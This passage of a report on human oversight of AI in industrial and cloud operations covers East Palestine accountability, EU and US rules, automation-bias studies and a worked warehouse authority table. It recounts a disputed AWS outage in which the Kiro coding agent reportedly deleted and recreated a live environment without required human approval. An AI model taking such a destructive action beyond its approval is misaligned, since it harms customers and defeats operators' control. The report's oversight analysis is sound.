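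The governor, first responders and hazardous-materials experts involved in the decision have said that the information they had that day made an explosion seem likely and the burn the best option. This is a good defence of the commander, because someone who believed those reports could reasonably have preferred a controlled fire to an explosion. It is a much weaker defence of those who supplied the reports. The car had cooled before the burn, so the case against them does not depend on hindsight.

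The commander therefore had formal authority over the decision and had to answer for it, but he lacked essential information and had very little time. The contractors had more of the information and strongly influenced the outcome without formally making the decision. Norfolk Southern also had a commercial interest in reopening its line. That is a reason for a commander to want a second opinion from outside the railroad, though it does not show that the interest affected the company's advice.

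Accountability for the accident took several forms. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action. In a separate settlement with the federal government, it agreed to lead an industry review of how responders make vent-and-burn decisions. The NTSB explained the decision publicly and directed its criticism at the commander's advisers. The duty to explain can also be legally separate from the duty to pay, as US law bars the use of any part of the FRA's accident report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident.

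### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

At East Palestine, people recommended an action and another person approved it. An AI agent can both choose an action and carry it out, which makes the decision's owner harder to identify. A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, illustrates the difficulty. It affected a computing service rather than operational technology, and it involved Kiro, a coding agent that can write and run software changes, rather than an anomaly detector.

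In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on cloud services. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

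Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve its changes. But Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and that these were wider than expected because of a human error. If that is right, the agent could act without the human approval that Amazon's policy required. The engineer may have believed that the approval rule still protected the system.

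Amazon denied that AI caused the outage. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and described the outage as an extremely limited event affecting one service in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026).

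Both accounts include excessive access and an AI tool, so they agree on more than the headlines imply. They differ on whether the agent's choice was also a cause. An outage can have two causes: narrower permissions might have made the deletion impossible, and a human engineer with the same permissions as the agent might have chosen a less drastic repair.

Amazon is probably right that a person could have caused the same outage, but the agent could still have made it more likely. If, for illustration, an engineer with the same permissions would delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent in one out of 100, giving the work to the agent would make such an outage 100 times more likely. The useful comparison, proposed by Qi and colleagues, is with what a person working without the AI would have done. No public evidence shows what that would have been in this case.

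A second incident, also in dispute, involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, according to several Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes a senior AWS employee, who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the second incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. If the employee is right, the managers who permitted unsupervised repairs share responsibility with the engineers who started them.

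The evidence for Kiro's role in the December outage is much weaker than the evidence for East Palestine. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the account of the outage came from four unnamed people, and Amazon has never published its internal report on the cause. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes Kiro's role as reported rather than established and includes Amazon's denial.

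"User error" also doesn't identify the owner. The user could be the engineer who started the agent or the person who configured the access controls, and they made different decisions. An engineer who saw the plan to delete the environment, had time to stop it and let it proceed would have owned the deletion. If nobody could see the plan before the agent carried it out, the last decision a person could have owned was to give the agent the permissions that allowed the deletion.

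## What laws and official guidance require

A company's industry and country determine whether it must name a person responsible for a shutdown or restart and give that person the means to decide. The main official guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only some industrial detectors, and its main duties do not apply yet. Older industry-specific rules are clearer about who may decide, although their drafters did not have AI in mind.

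### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

CISA and its eight partner agencies wrote their December 2025 principles for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Under their disclaimer, the principles impose no requirements and do not override existing legal duties. A court could still treat the principles as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety as opposed to cybersecurity. A company that accepts this cannot blame its software for a wrong shutdown. The agencies let the company decide which person is responsible, but they ask that everyone involved, from data owners and model developers to end users, have clearly defined tasks, partly to prevent confusion over liability after an incident.

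The agencies' advice on human involvement depends on whether the AI is passive or active. A passive system might recommend when to service a generator. Staff should put its recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. An active system directly influences the control of equipment. Because a problem can grow before operators notice it, the agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If AI updates the control logic, they suggest building in points where a person must intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's reading.

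The agencies' call to limit unsupervised control still allows some of it, but they give no test for when it is acceptable. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

The advice on passive systems suits slow decisions better than fast ones. A maintenance recommendation can wait a week for review, but a controller with six minutes to stop a pressure rise has no time to send an alert through change management. For her, the more useful advice is that companies should train staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do if it is wrong.

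The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. This would matter in cases like the disputed Amazon outage, in which an AI agent reportedly had the same permissions as an engineer. If the log attributes the agent's actions to the engineer, an investigator cannot easily tell which of them chose to delete the environment.

Companies should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation. For example, a plant might switch off a detector that misses two known faults in a monthly test. The fallback may be conventional automation or manual control, though the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills.

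They give no figure for an acceptable ratio of false positives to true positives. Their fictional business case for a generator-monitoring system has numerical targets for downtime (25% lower), maintenance costs (15% lower) and equipment effectiveness (10% higher), but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises one false alarm every four days. A vendor could call that rare, even though 99% of the alerts are false.

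### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers agents built on large language models in ordinary IT systems. It refers readers to the December principles for AI governance in operational technology, so it supplements those principles.

The agencies mainly advise using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would bar an agent from stopping a reactor's cooling pump. But they also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they all use the same model or the same faulty sensor.

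The agencies also recommend that each agent have its own identity and the minimum permissions for its task, and that no agent be able to change its own permissions. People should be able to interrupt a task while it is running, and to audit and reverse it afterwards. The company's policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. As in December, the agencies do not suggest who that should be.

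By default, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, but this depends on the agent recognising its uncertainty. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing over. An agent may fail to recognise its uncertainty, for example, when a fault is unlike anything in its training data.

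### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds providers, who develop AI systems or commission them and supply them under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems at work. It also covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, according to the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its human oversight duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

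#### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
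- disregard, override or reverse the output,
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a provider could satisfy Article 14 with a human in the loop or a human on the loop. The article also sets no minimum time for using a veto, but a provider that allows 60 seconds for a check that takes four minutes would find it hard to argue that anyone can oversee the system effectively.

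The clause on automation bias has two weaknesses. The 1999 experiment by Skitka and her co-authors suggested that knowing an aid can be wrong does little to stop people from following it. The clause also covers only excessive reliance, whereas the main error at Marshall was disbelieving a correct alarm. That error comes under the general requirement to interpret the output correctly.

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the company running the plant, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider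 and the authorities.

Article 26's requirement for authority and support is valuable because it makes the company responsible when an overseer lacks the power to act. An operator whose supervisor has told her to follow every recommendation does not have the required authority. The article does not list time as a requirement, although a court could reasonably treat it as part of the necessary support.

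#### Which industrial systems are high-risk

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first is if the system is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an independent assessment of that product. The second is if the system has a use listed in Annex III, unless it poses no significant risk of harm.

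The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list oil pipelines, railways, chemical plants or warehouses.

Besides being on the list, the AI must be a safety component. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this term. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not have one.

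This gives the provider considerable influence over its own obligations. One vendor could sell a vibration detector to power stations to reduce maintenance costs, while a competitor sold nearly identical software to protect against turbine failures that could injure workers. Only the competitor's product would clearly have a safety function. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, provides a partial safeguard by also including components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. That might cover the first vendor's detector if a plant depended on it for warnings, but it is unclear how broadly courts will interpret the definition.

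The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) may narrow the category further. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, to qualify under the draft, a critical-infrastructure system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes merely informative functions. A detector that only alerts a controller could count as merely informative. But a recital in the AI Act gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of safety components, and those systems mainly inform people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

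The dispute matters because Article 14 specifically addresses automation bias in systems that provide information or recommendations. If courts accept the narrow reading, the article will not apply to many such systems in power and water companies.

Applied to typical industrial and logistics systems, the rules give roughly the following results.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
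| Water-pressure monitor meant to warn of dangerous bursts | Probably | Water supply is listed, and a recital mentions pressure monitoring |
| Leak detector that closes valves on a gas-supply pipeline | Probably | Gas supply is listed, and the purpose is to prevent harm |
| Leak detector on an oil pipeline | Not under Annex III | Oil is not listed |
| Vibration detector sold to cut a power station's maintenance costs | Probably not | Electricity is listed, but saving money is not a safety function |
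| Cooling-pump detector at a chemical plant | Not under Annex III | Chemical production is not listed, though the detector could qualify as part of a regulated product such as pressure equipment |
| Wheel-bearing detector on a railway | Not under Annex III | Rail is not listed, and EU rail law governs rail equipment |
| Collision detector on a warehouse robot | Not directly | EU machinery law is to take over the relevant requirements |
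| Software that monitors warehouse workers' performance | Yes | A separate entry covers employment |

European equivalents of the Marshall spill, the East Palestine derailment and the cooling-pump accident would therefore all fall outside the critical-infrastructure entry.

The duty on AI literacy applies more widely, to every provider and deployer of AI. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus weakened this duty too. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

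#### When the duties begin

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Commission must also add AI requirements to machinery law, and these start on the same date (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

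High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A water company that installs a detector in November 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14 or 26. The EU's new product-liability rules start almost a year before these duties, so a vendor may be liable for a defective detector before the Act requires anyone to make human oversight of it possible.

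### Rules that already allocate authority

#### Pipeline control rooms in the United States

The US control-room management rule for hazardous-liquid pipelines, 49 CFR 195.446, applies to companies whose controllers monitor and control a pipeline through a computer system. A similar rule covers gas pipelines. Regulators issued both rules in December 2009, but companies did not yet have to comply when Enbridge's pipeline ruptured in July 2010.

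The company must define in writing a controller's authority and responsibilities in normal operation. It must also define the controller's role in abnormal conditions and emergencies, even when someone else detects the problem first. It must record handovers between shifts, limit working hours and check once a month for safety-related points that have produced false alarms. At least once a year, it must review each controller's workload to make sure the controller has enough time to analyse and react to alarms.

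These requirements cover several of the failures at Marshall, where the first shift did not tell the second about the alarms. They also make the company responsible for giving staff time to think, which the AI Act only implies.

Since 2017, the company has also had to define the roles and qualifications of anyone with authority to direct or override a controller's technical actions. This requirement would cover a supervisor who can order a restart. It might not have covered Enbridge's leak analysts, who had no formal authority over the operators but strongly influenced them. An AI detector that only makes recommendations has the same kind of influence.

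The rule neither bans nor requires automated action. A separate rule from 2022 requires special valves on many larger pipelines built or replaced since April 2023. The company may install valves that close automatically or that a controller closes remotely. After the company identifies a rupture, it must close the valves as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes. That limit would have done little at Marshall, where nobody identified the rupture for 17 hours.

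Neither rule mentions AI. US pipeline regulations define an alarm as a signal that equipment or processes are outside safety-related limits set by the operating company. An AI alert therefore counts as an alarm if the company treats the anomaly score as one of those limits. If the company calls the alerts advisory, it could argue that the monthly and yearly checks do not apply to them, even if its controllers rely on them heavily.

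#### Licensed operators at US nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation is more precise about who holds authority. Under 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may handle a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is operating. Nobody may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. An AI system that adjusted such equipment by itself would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

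The same regulations require a power reactor's protection system to start automatically when conditions approach the limits for fuel damage. Fast, well-understood hazards therefore trigger an automatic response, while licensed staff control other changes to the reactor's power.

In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is needed immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would give adequate protection. At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The rule specifies who may set the written procedure aside and what qualification that person needs, while CISA's statement that "humans" are responsible specifies neither.

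Operators must also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years to show the regulator that they can still run the plant. But the rules do not specify how to test whether an operator can recognise a wrong recommendation from an AI detector.

These provisions may change. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026.

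### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He found that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that the evidence indicates people lack. The policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because a human is supposedly checking them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who failed to catch the error.

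The same reasoning applies to the pump detector. A manager might approve it despite its many false alerts because an operator is supposed to check each one, even though the operator has neither the time nor the information to do so. If the manager would otherwise have rejected the detector or paid for a second sensor, the oversight requirement has helped put a poor system into use and created a moral crumple zone.

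The comparison is limited because Green studied decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, which may be impossible to check independently. A control-room operator can often look at another gauge, and can eventually tell from the equipment whether the operator or the system was right. Effective oversight is therefore more achievable in a plant, provided that the operator does look. A person's poor record as an overseer also does not show that the system would do better alone, and Green does not claim that it would. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

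#### The regulators' reply

Human oversight is only one safeguard, and the law places the burden on organisations. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and only then turn to other controls, information and training. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A provider of a high-risk detector therefore cannot lawfully leave a fixable defect in place and rely on the operator to compensate. The EDPS likewise writes that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses".

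It adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight, which Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024:

- the operator has the technical means to intervene and override the system,
- she has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its output,
- she has agency, meaning that she is really able to override it when appropriate,
- her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to reduce risk.

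The EDPS says that individual operators should not bear sole responsibility for meeting these conditions. Employers have to provide enough time, training and protection from reprisals. In Poland, local managers at the public employment service discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, so the staff's formal power to override it was of little use.

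The condition about intentions adds to the idea of owning a decision. A supervisor may have the authority, information and time to refuse a restart, and know that he will have to answer for the decision, yet still approve it because his bonus depends on output. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests above fairness and were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. The result is only suggestive for industry, because safety differs from fairness and a control-room operator may be in danger herself. It still gives a regulator reason to look at how a company rewards its overseers.

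The EDPS largely agrees with Green about blame. It names industrial control rooms among the places where staff should not become scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system let so many alerts build up and why the procedures did not help. At East Palestine, those questions shift attention from the analyst who did not notice the Salem alert to the railroad that had assigned him to watch its entire network.

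The EDPS also proposes that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the company should presume that the system is making the decisions and apply safeguards to match. A vendor could then not avoid scrutiny by calling a detector "advisory". It is difficult to decide how much reliance should trigger this presumption. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether officers deferred to the system or agreed with it after considering the case, so an auditor would also need to know what they did when the system was wrong.

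The EDPS paper has no legal force over industrial plants and says that it does not interpret the law. Most of its examples come from medicine, policing and public services. Its conditions are still specific enough for a plant to check whether it meets them, and they counter the claim that oversight can only be symbolic.

These requirements do not fully meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 requires a provider to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26 requires a deployer to choose suitable people. Neither expressly requires the company to show that those people catch the system's errors under realistic conditions. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure the performance of human oversight, and for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval, before deployment. Until such measures exist, a company could document training, authority and a working stop button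 and still not know whether its operators would recognise a false alert from a loose sensor.

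## Ways to keep human judgement in practice

Companies can keep their operators' judgement effective in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others. These are easier to compare using one example, an invented cold-storage warehouse that keeps food frozen with ammonia, a refrigerant that is toxic to breathe. Compressors in a machinery room circulate the ammonia through coolers in six cold rooms, where staff pick orders. An AI anomaly detector monitors pressures, temperatures, liquid levels and compressor vibration. When the readings suggest a leak, it recommends closing the valve that supplies one of the rooms. A refrigeration operator is always on duty, with a shift supervisor on site and a refrigeration engineer on call.

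The detector raises 100 leak alerts a year, of which five are real. Closing a valve needlessly costs $2,000 in interrupted work, and failing to stop a real leak costs $500,000 on average. The action threshold, the probability of a leak above which closing the valve is cheaper than carrying on, is therefore about 0.4%. Each alert has a 5% chance of being real, so an operator who knows nothing else is justified in closing the valve, but following every alert would cost $190,000 a year in needless closures. A good check could save most of that money without letting a real leak continue.

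### Fewer alerts and independent readings

Fewer false alerts give operators more time for each alert and more reason to take it seriously. Suppose that 60 of the warehouse's false alerts occur during defrosting, when hot gas melts the ice on a cooler and changes the pressures. Muting the detector during defrosts would leave 40 alerts and raise the share of true ones from 5% to 12.5%. But defrosting can also cause pressure surges that damage pipes, and a muted detector could not warn operators of them. Giving the detector the defrost schedule, so that it can learn the normal pattern, is safer but requires retraining and new tests. In the formaldehyde-plant simulation, ranking alarms by priority reduced failures during the alarm flood, although this may have been due to chance.

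Independent data can help the operator judge the alerts that remain. Suppose that each cold room has two gas sensors that do not feed the detector. Each sensor gives a high reading in 90% of leaks and in 2% of cases without one. One high reading raises the probability of a leak from 5% to about 70%. One normal reading lowers it from 5% to about 0.5%, which is still just above the action threshold, so the operator should not dismiss the alert yet. If the other sensor also gives a normal reading, the probability falls to about 0.05%, and she can leave the valve open. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may be untrue of two identical sensors that the same technician calibrated on the same day.

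Installing sensors does not ensure that anyone reads them. In the 1999 flight experiment, participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. A later experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, tested two ways of getting people to check. The experimenters told some participants that they must verify every instruction, rather than that they could, and added the word "Verify" to the messages shown to half the participants. Neither measure significantly reduced errors.

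The warehouse could do more than show a prompt. The operator could close the valve at once, but the screen would accept a dismissal only after she had entered both gas readings. Dismissal is the more dangerous choice, and this makes it slightly harder. The step adds perhaps 20 seconds to each dismissal, and a tired operator may type a plausible number without looking, so the system should also store the actual readings.

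### Explanations that people can check

Explainable AI shows a person what a system's output is based on, for example by highlighting part of a picture. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). A shift of Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All saw the AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI had located a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists used similar aids to look for lung lesions on X-rays.

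| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

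Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless cases. With the heatmap, the factory workers improved in every respect and took no longer. Without it, they did worse than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. The radiologists also became more accurate overall because they accepted the AI's correct predictions more often, but they caught fewer of its mistakes.

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers had a picture of a faultless product. They could see whether a component was missing by comparing the highlighted spot with the same spot in the picture. An X-ray has no such reference. This fits the argument in *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, that explanations help mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to examine the output.

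#### When the highlight is wrong or incomplete

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) examined what happens when the explanation is wrong. The experiment simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, using a made-up AI whose errors the researchers controlled. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any of 81 chocolate bars in a picture was faulty. They always saw the AI's verdict first, and in half the trials a red box also marked the supposed fault.

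In the second of two experiments, with 30 participants, a correctly placed box cut errors from 32.7% to 1.9%. A box around an intact bar, with the real fault elsewhere, raised errors from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye-tracking suggests errors rose because many participants checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong with it and stopped looking. With a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the picture instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

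The boxes still helped overall because most were correct. In a set of 150 pictures, correct boxes prevented about 22 errors and misplaced ones caused about four. A plant can't assume the same balance, because misplaced highlights are probably more common with unfamiliar faults, where staff most need to search for themselves.

A project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funding body, proposes the hypothesis that people rely too heavily on incomplete highlights, which mark one fault and leave another unmarked. The chocolate experiments don't test this, because each picture contained at most one fault. When the AI missed the only fault and showed no box, errors rose from 43.1% to 50.9% in the blocks with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result for misplaced boxes makes it plausible that people also rely too heavily on incomplete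 ones, but the size of the effect is unknown.

People may also fail to object when an explanation reveals a bad reason. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller (2026) found that participants rated an AI more highly when it took account of relevant features, but generally did not mind when it also used an irrelevant one. Participants gave ratings rather than making inspection decisions, but the finding still casts doubt on whether operators will discover a detector's flaws just by reading its explanations.

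For the warehouse, the best explanation would point to something the operator can check. For example, "Liquid level falling in room 4 with the supply valve open" gives her two readings to compare with other instruments. She could read the gas sensors in less time than she would need to study a bar chart of the model's 30 most influential inputs.

#### Stating how uncertain the alert is

The screen could also show that five of the last 100 similar alerts were real. The operator would then know that she needs to check the alert, which she could not tell from an unexplained anomaly score. This requires keeping the record of past outcomes up to date.

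If the screen shows only "5%", she could also wrongly ignore the alert, even though that probability is more than ten times the action threshold. The screen should therefore show the threshold beside the probability, with the name of the manager who approved the threshold.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Under this measure, the operator looks at the readings and records what she thinks is happening before she sees the AI's recommendation, so it cannot influence her search. The chocolate experiments indirectly support this, since participants with a misplaced box cut their search short. The experiments do not show that asking for a judgement first would have prevented the errors.

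The main drawback is that the operator does the whole diagnosis even when the AI could have shortened it. She may also become attached to her first answer and reject better advice, as the weaker students in Douer and Meyer's study did when they overruled a system more accurate than they were. The warehouse could use the measure for one in ten of its less urgent alerts and skip it when a delay of minutes would matter.

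Having operators decide even a small sample of cases without the AI also gives the company a record it needs to notice fading skills and to judge, after an accident, whether an unaided person would have made the same mistake.

### Accountability for being right

If making people accountable works, it does so by giving them a reason to check before they act. In the 1999 flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds. This was only a correlation, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts this result with the unreliable effect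 of greater proficiency with AI.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those who were accountable.

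The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel accountable, so the experiment may have added little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this finding does not show that a company policy could produce the same effect.

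Operators' incentives depend on what they are held accountable for. If a warehouse judges its operator by how quickly she clears alerts, she has a reason not to read the sensors. If it counts only missed leaks, she can protect herself by closing every valve. Holding her accountable for accuracy means counting both missed leaks and unnecessary closures, and asking how she reached each decision. A supervisor could discuss five randomly chosen alerts with each operator every month, including some that ended well. With 12 operators and ten minutes per alert, this would take ten hours of the supervisor's time each month and another ten hours of the operators' time between them.

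Before introducing the reviews, the company should make sure operators have the authority, information and time to refuse a recommendation, because accountability won't improve their decisions otherwise.

### Practice without the detector

Regular manual operation preserves operators' skills and shows whether they still understand the process. For example, each operator might run the refrigeration system for two hours every three months with their AI display switched off, while a colleague watches the AI display in another room. For 12 operators, that takes 96 hours a year, plus the colleague's time. The automatic gas trips stay on throughout.

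Manual operation gives staff practice only in ordinary conditions, so they also need drills in which the detector fails. One drill should contain a wrong recommendation, and another a leak that the detector does not report. Staff need to practise these separately because, in Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias helped only with wrong instructions. Participants who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, a follow-up with professional pilots found no training effect.

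There is good reason to expect more from drills than from that training, because operators practise finding the fault instead of hearing about the bias. However, the best evidence for drills is indirect, since it concerns what people lose without practice. General lessons about AI are not a substitute. RAND cites a study of clinical decision support in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users. At the warehouse, the standard could be to find an unannounced leak within ten minutes using only the ordinary instruments.

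### A second reviewer and the right to object

Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. This may be because both members were responsible for monitoring the same display, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. That resembles a control room in which the second reviewer has other duties. Skitka's report also cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as they did alone, probably because each relied on the others.

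The warehouse should reserve second reviews for decisions that can wait, mainly restarts. The engineer would look at the gas readings and the leak test before hearing the supervisor's opinion, and record a conclusion separately. This may delay a restart by an hour.

A protected channel for dissent lets people outside the approval process object, such as a contractor who smells ammonia. At East Palestine, the chemical manufacturer's disagreement never reached the incident commander. A restart form could require the names of everyone who objected, their reasons and a written reply from the manager. Anyone on site could also phone the on-call engineer directly. The company would not discipline staff for an objection made in good faith, even if it proved wrong.

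The evidence for channels for raising objections in this setting comes from accidents, which show that withheld objections can be disastrous but not how often a form would have brought them out. Some objections will be mistaken and cause delay, but the delay does little harm compared with restarting a leaking system. An independent test can settle most disagreements about whether ammonia is escaping.

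### An authority table for the warehouse

These measures depend on deciding beforehand who may take which actions. In the table below, the AI detector produces the alerts about the bearing and the suspected leak, while conventional gas sensors produce the machinery-room alert.

| | Worn compressor bearing | Suspected leak in a cold room | High gas reading in the machinery room |
|---|---|---|---|
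| Time to harm | About two weeks | About 30 minutes | A minute or less |
| Can staff reverse the response? | Yes | Yes, with no loss of stock for six hours | Yes, with no loss of stock for six hours |
| Who decides | Refrigeration engineer | Operator on duty | Engineers, when they set the trip |
| Default if nobody answers | Compressor keeps running; alert goes to a deputy after 24 hours | Staff get an alarm to leave the room and its supply valve closes after 10 minutes | Compressors stop, fans start and the evacuation alarm sounds immediately |
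| Who authorises restart | Refrigeration engineer | Shift supervisor, if the engineer agrees | Site manager, if the engineer agrees and any emergency services have released the building |

#### The compressor bearing

A bearing usually wears out gradually, and two weeks leaves time to measure the vibration by hand. The engineer decides because diagnosing a bearing takes expertise that the operator may lack. Stopping the compressor is easy to reverse, since staff can restart it if the bearing is sound.

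If a needless stop costs $5,000 and a wrecked compressor costs $60,000, stopping is justified only when the chance of a real fault is above about 8%. An alert that is true 5% of the time therefore justifies an inspection but not a stop, so the compressor keeps running by default. Waiting 24 hours for an answer uses only one of the 14 days available, and a conventional vibration trip protects people nearby if the wear suddenly speeds up. The engineer can authorise the restart alone because she has inspected the bearing and an error would mainly damage the machine.

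#### The suspected leak

A small leak would make the air in a cold room harmful in an estimated thirty minutes. Engineers would have to calculate this time for each room, since the other entries depend on it. The food stays frozen for about six hours without cooling, so a mistaken closure does little harm if staff correct it within that time.

The operator decides because she is on site and can read both gas sensors within two minutes. If she doesn't respond within ten minutes, the valve closes automatically, because the 5% probability of a leak is far above the 0.4% threshold for closing it. Ten minutes is five times as long as the check needs and leaves 20 minutes before anyone comes to harm. Because the valve can close without her approval, she is "on the loop", and her screen should show a countdown.

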